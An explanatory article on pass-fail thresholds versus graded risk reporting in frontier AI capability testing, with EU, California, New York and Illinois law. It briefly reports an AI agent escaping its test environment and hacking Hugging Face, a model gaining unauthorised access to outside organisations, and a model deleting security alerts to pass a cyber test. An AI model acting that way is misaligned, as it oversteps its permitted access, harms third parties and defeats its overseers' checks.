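# Pass-fail thresholds and open-ended risk characterization in frontier model testing

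## The two questions that frontier model testing is asked to answer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test it for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. In some countries, a government body tests it too. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, may look like ordinary benchmarks, with a list of tasks and a score, but a bad result can delay a release, trigger extra security or bring a legal duty into force.

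People want two things from frontier model tests. One is a determination, a yes-or-no conclusion about whether a model is above a threshold or whether its risk is acceptable. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated duty or safeguard applies. The other is a risk characterization, a graded account of what a model can do, how that could lead to harm, and how uncertain the account is. A single test run can inform both, and the two can then seem to conflict.

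### One test, from task to score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Nobody can test that directly, because having the model attack a real system, such as a hospital's network, would itself cause harm. The testers instead use forty proxy tests, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. Each task gives the model a small program with one planted flaw, a tool for running code, and an hour. The program holds a secret string, and the model solves the task by extracting it.

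In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a shared guide to running such tests by AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It covers automatically graded tests. It does not address the special problems of agents (models that use tools over many steps, as in the example), though the network expects its practices to apply to many tests of agents too.

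Evaluators should first settle why they are testing and then define precisely what they are measuring, because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the score. A usable definition is specific, such as "can exploit one planted flaw in a small program, unaided, within an hour" rather than "is dangerous at hacking."

Next the testers set the protocol: the wording of the prompts, the tools, how much the model may reason before it answers, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards (the measures that make it refuse harmful requests) are on. They then try to improve the protocol through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get the model to show its full ability. A model that fails with a poor prompt may well succeed with a better one.

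The tuning has to happen on tasks other than the ones that count. Neglecting this is, in the words of the International Network, "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Its suggested starting point is to use two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the pool for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. On that rule of thumb the testers need something like 130 to 200 tasks in all to have forty left for the final run, which is a lot of small programs to write. (The rule is loose. What usually matters is the absolute number of tasks available for tuning, so someone with a very large pool can spend a smaller share of it.)

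The final run consists of trials, each a single attempt at a task. The guide recommends several trials per task because a model's answers vary between attempts, even at settings meant to suppress randomness. The example uses only one per task. A short script compares the model's answer with the secret string, so grading requires no judgement. When tasks call for free-form answers, a second language model can grade them against a written rubric, and the testers check a sample of its grades against human ones.

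Someone should read the transcripts before anyone relies on the total. The score may be too low because the model refused a task it could have solved, or too high because it found a solution file that the testers forgot to delete. The company hosting the model may also have served a degraded version. In this example, the transcripts show none of these problems, and the model solved 3 of the 40 tasks, a success rate of 7.5%.

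### Below 15%, or somewhere between 2% and 20%

If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a success rate of 15% or more on tasks like these, someone must tell the company whether this model reaches that threshold. That person compares 7.5% with 15% and reports that the model is below it. The extra safeguards do not apply, and the release can go ahead.

A risk characterization would include more information from the same data. The measured rate is 7.5%, and the 95% confidence interval (a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions) runs from about 2% to about 20%, so it includes the threshold. That rate applies to one attempt per task, one hour and this set of tools. A careful writer would add which three tasks the model solved, how close it came on the others, and whether solving puzzles like these helps anyone break into a real network.

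Neither writer has made a mistake, but "below" leaves out how uncertain the result is. Ruling a capability in means showing that a model has it, and ruling it out means showing that the model lacks it. If the capability is defined as a true success rate of at least 15%, solving three tasks out of forty does neither, though it suggests that the model lacks the capability. A model whose true rate is exactly 15% has crossed the threshold, but if it has the same independent chance of solving each task, it will solve three or fewer of the forty about 13% of the time. That result is a false negative, because it places the model below a threshold it has crossed.

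Luck can also produce a false positive, a result that places a model above a threshold it has not crossed. A model with a true rate of 10% will solve six or more of the forty tasks, and so score at least 15% on the test, about one time in five.

More tasks would make both accidents rarer but would not fix weak elicitation, where the test fails to bring out what the model can do. The same model might solve nine tasks instead of three if it had three hours instead of one, or ten attempts, or a better debugger. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it reflects only chance variation under fixed settings. A tester could run four thousand tasks with a poor prompt and get a very narrow interval around a score that is too low.

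### Who needs which answer

A regulator enforcing a legal duty eventually needs a yes-or-no answer, because the duty either applies to a company or does not. A company's release committee needs one too. Its members may spend days on graded evidence, but they must then decide whether to release the model. Many developers state their thresholds in a safety framework, a published document that also describes their tests and safeguards for severe risks.

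Most government AI institutes are in a different position. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which is now the AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In an early description of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and that it was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it tested. The AI Security Institute has also written that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

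Its first published results illustrate reporting without a threshold. Staff compared language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. With the security firm Trail of Bits, they also broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks, compared models with experts on each, and concluded that a model might make a novice more capable at a limited number of them. That conclusion was expert judgement, and nobody had measured how novices did without a model. Both findings could help an official decide which risks to watch, but they would be of very little use to an enforcement lawyer.

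The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. In October 2026 the UK's minister for AI told Parliament that they were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the government had spent the preceding weeks working with the labs and with Washington to retain access to models before their release, which the labs grant voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and another is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The institute grades risk partly because Britain has no national threshold for certifying a model as "below". The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament,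 to decide which risks are acceptable.

The access problem may ease. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that in October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require developers to test their models.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security. When NIST (2026) announced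 new agreements in May, it noted that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

It is harder to track what happens to the American results. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether the framework contained thresholds.

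Two other bodies fit neither pattern. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it must decide whether those rules have been met. It also takes part in measurement research, and its Safety Unit has written for a series on evaluation practice that includes *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, a Canadian government department. South Korea's AI Safety Institute evaluates models under the country's AI Basic Act, but the science ministry enforces the act, so the institute's testers can report graded findings and leave the yes-or-no decision to officials.

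### What the institutes have agreed about testing

These bodies answer to very different authorities, but they agree on several points about testing. All of them belong to the International Network, which listed its points of consensus in February 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The first is that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and should refer to that purpose in their report. The members also agree that the settings should suit the purpose, since testers may want to measure a model's best-case performance or its performance under expected real-world use. They call uncertainty estimates critical, and want evaluators to describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation used.

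A model's score can change substantially depending on whether testers measure the best case or realistic use. Testers interested in what a skilled and patient attacker could extract would measure the best case. They would switch the safeguards off, tune the prompts to the model, allow it a great deal of reasoning, and perhaps count a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. Testers interested in what happens when a typical user asks would measure realistic use by leaving the safeguards on, phrasing requests as ordinary users do, and averaging over single attempts. The model in the example might solve nine of the forty tasks (22.5%) in the best case, which is above the threshold, and one (2.5%) in realistic use, which is far below it.

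The International Network's July guide recommends keeping scoring criteria the same across models, so that comparisons reflect the models' answers rather than differences in scoring. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to learn what each model is capable of, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do. Evaluators should also match their statistics to their aim, using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. They should record whether safeguards were on and justify the choice. The guide uses "capability elicitation" a little more broadly than is common in work on dangerous capabilities, to include bringing a model up to the level it would show in practice as well as pushing it to its upper bound.

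The members agree less on questions closer to a decision. They have not settled whether evaluations should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. Without one, it is hard to justify a threshold of 15% rather than 5% or 40%. The guide also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator who follows every step and gets 3 out of 40 will find no instruction on whether to report that result as "below" the threshold.

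The nearest thing to one is the advice on working with limited resources that the French member, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, gives in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice is that evaluators should be clear at the outset about which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. In the example, that means asking the release committee before the run what it would do if the model solved three tasks, or six.

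## Find out what the law requires someone to decide

The developer in the example can ask its release committee which test result would change the decision, but the committee can't settle all of the answer itself. Several laws now require a yes-or-no decision about frontier models, though not always about the same thing. In the European Union, somebody must decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable, while in California the decision is about whether the company kept the promises it published. A result of three solved tasks out of forty is directly relevant to the first decision and may have very little to do with the second.

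### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Test scores alone can't establish whether a risk meets this definition, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has systemic risk unless the provider persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it does not (a "rebuttable presumption").

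The first yes-or-no decision about a model above that line therefore requires no capability test. A developer can work out from its chips and training time whether a model will cross the line, often before training ends. Test results can matter if the provider contests the presumption. They can also count against a provider. Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission classify a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and the criteria include capability evaluations.

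Training compute is an increasingly crude stand-in. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers these models, wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The experts urged the Commission to update that threshold, explore thresholds that take capability into account, and create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption.

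### From open-ended testing to "acceptable"

The Code of Practice is voluntary. A company that signs it adopts one recognised way of meeting its duties under the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information.

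Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The forty-task test falls under cyber offence, and the developer would need much more than the test score.

Signatories must first test the model (Measure 3.2). They must run state-of-the-art evaluations and also do open-ended testing, with a view to "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The open-ended testing has no pass mark. In the example, testers would spend time on problems outside the forty tasks, to find the limits of the model's ability and any behaviour nobody had thought to look for. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Signatories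 must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators.

The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). It may express this estimate as a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid that sets likelihood against impact, a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, or a probability distribution. This is a risk characterization, and signatories must produce one for every systemic risk they identify. To turn a success rate of 7.5% into such an estimate, someone has to model how an ability to solve small puzzles might lead to damage in a real network, how often, and how bad it would be.

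Thresholds appear only after that (Measure 4.1), when the company defines "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must refer to model capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. They are compulsory for the four risks above. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

The company must also build in a safety margin, a gap between the measured result and the level it judges unacceptable. The margin has to allow for three kinds of trouble:

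- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because of weak elicitation or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, or someone may get around them.

Suppose the developer has set a tier at a 15% success rate and its model scored 7.5%. If more time and more attempts would raise the score to 22.5%, the apparent margin came from how the developer ran the test. A company that reported only "below 15%" would not have shown that its margin was wide enough.

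The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify how wide it must be. The company chooses the tiers, the margin and the criteria for acceptability. This gives it a lot of discretion, though having to justify all of these choices reduces it.

The company must then decide whether to proceed (Measure 4.2), and may do so only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable". This rule covers developing and using the model as well as selling it, so it applies even to a model kept in-house. If the risks are not acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead. It may also have to hold the model back, restrict it or recall it.

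A model can reach a tier without failing. The company's safety framework has to describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and a very capable model may still pose an acceptable risk with those safeguards in place. People who argue over whether a model has "crossed the line" often confuse the determination about capability with the one about risk.

Finally, the company must write a Model Report (Measure 7.2). In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the safety margins, explain how it reached its decision, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is useful because a later reader can check whether any of the conditions has occurred. The forty-task developer, for example, might list "if users gain access to a better debugger" or "if the model gets three hours per task". The company must also provide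 the relevant evaluation results, a description of its elicitation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The company must send the report to the EU AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with the justification straight away. The company itself decides whether the graded evidence supports releasing the model, and it does not need the Commission's approval beforehand.

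### The exemption for similar models

Companies release many variants of their models, and repeating the full process for each would be wasteful. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. For example, such a model doesn't need independent outside evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

To qualify, the company compares the new model with a "safe reference model". It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on all light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability.

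Without that allowance, almost no model would qualify. If a new model were exactly as capable as the one it was compared with, it would still have a roughly even chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. It would score level or lower on all of ten independent benchmarks only about once in a thousand comparisons.

But the Code also requires companies to allow for measurement error, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", when they judge these conditions. Suppose the reference model solves 60% of 200 tasks and the new one solves 58% of another 200 like them. The new model looks slightly weaker, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to about 8 points better. A company that took the margin seriously would have trouble calling the new model "similarly safe" on that benchmark alone. It could run more tasks, or show that a gain of 8 points would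 not materially increase the risk, since the Code lets companies disregard such minor increases.

The exemption is weaker in what it requires of the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison can then rest on little more than a lack of evidence that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

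### What the Commission can decide for itself

Until August 2026, the EU AI Office could only discuss these requirements with companies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate companies and enforce the requirements through the office. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

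The office usually starts by requesting documents or information under Article 91. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't enough to assess whether the provider is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It doesn't need to suspect the provider of breaking a rule to do this.

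The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Several of its provisions would please anyone who has tried to test a model through a slow public interface:

- The Commission can request access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to and including whatever access the company's own employees have.
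- The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
- The Commission may appoint independent experts. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had contracts in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the choice.

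These powers address a weakness in the Code, under which the company grades its own work. An evaluator with such access could rerun the forty tasks with longer time limits to check whether the 7.5% holds up.

If the office finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply, add safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept binding commitments from the provider and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies settle without a formal finding of infringement. A case could therefore lead to a changed product without anyone officially deciding that the risk was unacceptable.

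In urgent cases, the Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one that holds at first sight, before the full inquiry) that the provider has infringed the Act. An alarming test result would help to show urgency, but on this wording the Commission would also have to point to an apparent breach, which could be a missing or plainly inadequate risk assessment.

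Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even the decision to fine, the most formal determination in the system, starts with preliminary findings. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send these to the provider and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can include evidence and run to 50 pages, not counting annexes.

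All publicly reported uses of these powers are requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than thirty providers and covered both the safety of advanced models and copyright. In September a Commission spokesman mentioned the possibility of recalls, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

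The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the condition for an evaluation under Article 92 is met. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. By early December, no evaluation, ordered measure or fine was publicly known.

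How often that happens may depend on staffing. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. Christoph describes the unit that oversees these models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. An office with few staff and few outside evaluators to call on has good reason to prefer letters and settlements to running its own tests.

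### California: a yes or no about promises

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. This number is part of the law's definition of a covered model, so a developer can't avoid coverage by showing that its model is harmless. The main duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some critics fear a "regulatory cliff", with companies deliberately staying just under the compute or revenue threshold.

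A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework on catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards in response. When it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

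The yes-or-no question under the statute is whether the developer followed its own framework and truthfully described the risks and its compliance. The statute sets no capability or risk threshold of its own, and it does not prohibit releasing a model that is too dangerous.

That changes what a test result can prove. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that solves at least 15% of the tasks in single attempts. If the model solves six of forty and the company releases it without the added safeguards, the company has broken its promise and therefore the law, even if the model's true rate is 10% and it solved six by luck. If the model solves three, the company has kept this promise, even if the true rate is above 15%. But if the company promises only to "consider further safeguards as cyber capabilities become significant", it is hard to think of a score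 that would put it in breach. A more precise framework is therefore easier to sue over, though even fairly detailed wording can leave room for argument, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model showed.

California's duty to be truthful makes up for some of this by making graded reporting the safer choice legally as well as scientifically. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. If a model solved three of forty tasks, a company that announced "our tests rule out this capability" could face liability, while one that published the score, the interval and the test conditions would be at much less legal risk.

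Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, and a negligible share for the largest.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general's ability to detect violations will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and official suspicion. An earlier draft of the law would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted text does not include them.

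The law's defenders see a more coherent design. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an approach in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. On this view, the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make, and says the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

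The statute's text provides more for trusting companies than for verifying what they report. State officials receive incident reports and regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models that companies use internally, and the law protects employees who report violations. But it gives no official the power to test a model or to demand the full results behind a published summary. The Carnegie description fits better as a plan for implementing the law than as an account of what it already provides.

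### New York tried a different question, and Illinois added an auditor

New York at first went further. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which the governor signed in December 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This required a yes-or-no decision about the risk itself, which a court would ultimately have had to make. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests.

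The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed all of that before it took effect and substituted a text close to California's, which applies from 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (previously $30 million). The ban on unreasonable risk was vague, so a developer with an inconclusive result could not have known whether the ban covered its model. The replacement is much easier to apply, but under it no court will decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

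New York's version is a little stricter than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles its thresholds and safeguards, which gives the state an argument against an empty framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may add reporting requirements.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have a framework like California's and to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published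 documents.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The word "substantially" means the auditor has to judge the degree of compliance before answering yes or no, much as an accountant does when giving an opinion on a set of accounts. The opinion covers only compliance, so a developer could get a clean report for faithfully following a framework with reckless thresholds. However, the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, so a competent auditor would want to compare the published claims with the underlying results. In the example, someone outside the company would then ask why the developer had allowed one hour per task.

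### The designs side by side

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. The European and American approaches both use these frameworks, but to answer different questions.

| Law | What is binary | Who determines it | On what evidence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: coverage | Does the model have systemic risk? | The Commission, if the provider contests the presumption or if the Commission classifies the model itself | Training compute above 10^25 operations and the provider's case against the presumption, or other criteria such as capability evaluations | None for being covered |
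| EU Code of Practice | Is the risk acceptable? | The developer | Evaluations, open-ended testing, risk estimates and a safety margin | None of its own; the Act's penalties apply to breaches of the Act |
| EU AI Act: enforcement | Has the provider infringed the Act? | The Commission | Documents, answers to requests, and the Commission's own evaluations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a recall |
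| California SB 53 | Did the developer follow its framework, report as required and describe the risks truthfully? | A court, if the attorney general sues | The framework, published summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | A court, if the attorney general sues | As in California, plus anything the new office requires | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
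| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus whether the developer "substantially complied" | An auditor each year; a court, if the attorney general sues | As in California, plus the auditor's access to unredacted material | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Does the law need pass-fail results?

Every row of the table ends in a yes-or-no decision, but none requires a test to produce it. The table therefore doesn't support the common argument that the law can't work without pass-fail testing.

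The Code is the hardest case for the claim because signatories must produce both a pass-fail result and a graded account of the risk. A company could not complete the process by reporting only that a model scored below the threshold. It has to know how far the score might be off to work out a safety margin, and what the score depended on to list the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. A graded account alone would not be enough either, because the company needs measurable tiers for each of the four risks and someone must finally decide whether to go ahead.

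Because tiers must be measurable, a company can write each one as a benchmark score, and the elaborate assessment could well shrink to checking a number. But the company must also justify how using those tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. It would have to explain to the AI Office, for example, why a model that solves 14% of some small puzzles is fine to release and one that solves 15% isn't. Whether the office presses for a good explanation depends on its staffing and its willingness to challenge companies, and its record so far consists of a few months of letters.

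In the American states, the developer's promise has to be clear-cut. A framework could commit the developer to add safeguards whenever the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's score reaches 15%. A court could enforce that rule as easily as one about the raw score, and the answer would still be yes or no. For the model that solved three tasks out of forty, the interval runs up to about 20%, so the developer would have to add the safeguards.

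## Write a threshold that a test can decide

A court could enforce a threshold of 15%, but the developer still has to explain where the number came from and why it matters how many small programs a model can break into. The explanation has to connect a harm, a capability that would enable the harm, a proxy test for the capability, and a cut-off score on the test.

### From a harm to a score

In the running example, the harm might be an attack that shuts down a hospital's network. The capability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, the proxy test is the set of forty programs, and the cut-off is six programs solved. A mistake anywhere in the chain makes the final number misleading, however carefully the testers measure it.

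OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a real example of such a chain. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model, in this case a coding model. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill and a threshold for each test.

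A developer can misjudge which capability a harm requires, because future attackers may not work like past ones. A human crew needs consistency partly because every failed attempt takes time. A model that makes ten thousand quick attempts on ten thousand targets might do severe damage even if nearly all of them fail, but a threshold that required consistent success would not count that model as dangerous.

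The step from capability to proxy test is usually weaker, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles with a hidden string like the forty tasks, test isolated skills along pre-scripted attack paths. CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real software flaws, covers only web applications. The Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks, has less clutter than a real network and no defenders to notice and stop the model. A model could do well on all three and still be unable to attack a well-defended company, so OpenAI calls excelling on them "necessary but not sufficient" for its High level.

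A model can also pass a proxy test in a way the testers never intended. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to evade a network's defences, but its early attempts set off too many alerts. It then found a key in an exposed log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model failed, and OpenAI reported the result as a fail. Another tester could reasonably have recorded a pass, because a real attacker would have used the key too.

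The cut-off score depends on how many attempts count. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if any one of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will pass 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16). On CVE-Bench, OpenAI instead averages single attempts because it wants to measure consistency. This choice can change a score substantially. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

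One way to check whether a company derived its threshold from a harm is to change the harm and see if the threshold changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, includes harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The cyber threshold is almost word for word the same in both. One capability could enable harm on either scale, so using the same threshold may be right, but that choice needs an argument.

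### Risk, capability or score

A company can set a threshold for risk, capability or test scores. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to a one-in-10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack costing $1 billion. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as exploiting unknown flaws unaided. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish between these two types. A score threshold is a test result, such as six tasks out of forty.

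A risk threshold concerns the harm people want to avoid and takes account of safeguards, but no test measures that risk. Someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and two careful teams could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. New York's repealed ban on "unreasonable risk" was a threshold of this type, and it didn't specify a number.

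A capability threshold lets testers investigate a model before release without guessing how many criminals want to misuse it. But the result doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable, and people can disagree about what the threshold's wording means.

A score threshold is the easiest kind to check and to aim for. Gallagher gives the example of xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold didn't apply to models designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

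The threshold did some good, because anyone could see that 71.9 is more than 50 and ask xAI for an explanation. But xAI had not settled in advance which models the threshold covered. The 49% could reflect a more honest model, training aimed at the benchmark, or luck, and no one can tell which from the score.

These types work best together, when a risk estimate justifies the threshold, a capability defines it and a score triggers action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends roughly this. A company would state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then choose measurable indicators to keep the risk below that level, with a safety margin.

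OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High as a capability threshold and gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a "holistic judgment". A score above an indicative threshold therefore prompts further inquiry but doesn't settle whether the model has reached High.

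### Fix the line before the results are in

If a developer publishes its threshold early, it can start building safeguards before the model is finished, and a regulator knows what to ask for. Publishing early also makes the decision harder to manipulate.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, above the threshold of 15%. In a run of forty tasks, it will solve five or fewer, and so score below the threshold, about 16% of the time. If the developer can run five versions of the test on fresh tasks and decide afterwards which one was official, the model will score below the threshold on at least one of them about 58% of the time (1 − 0.84^5). The developer can then choose that version without falsifying anything, because it only needs a plausible argument in its favour and people who want to release a model tend to find one.

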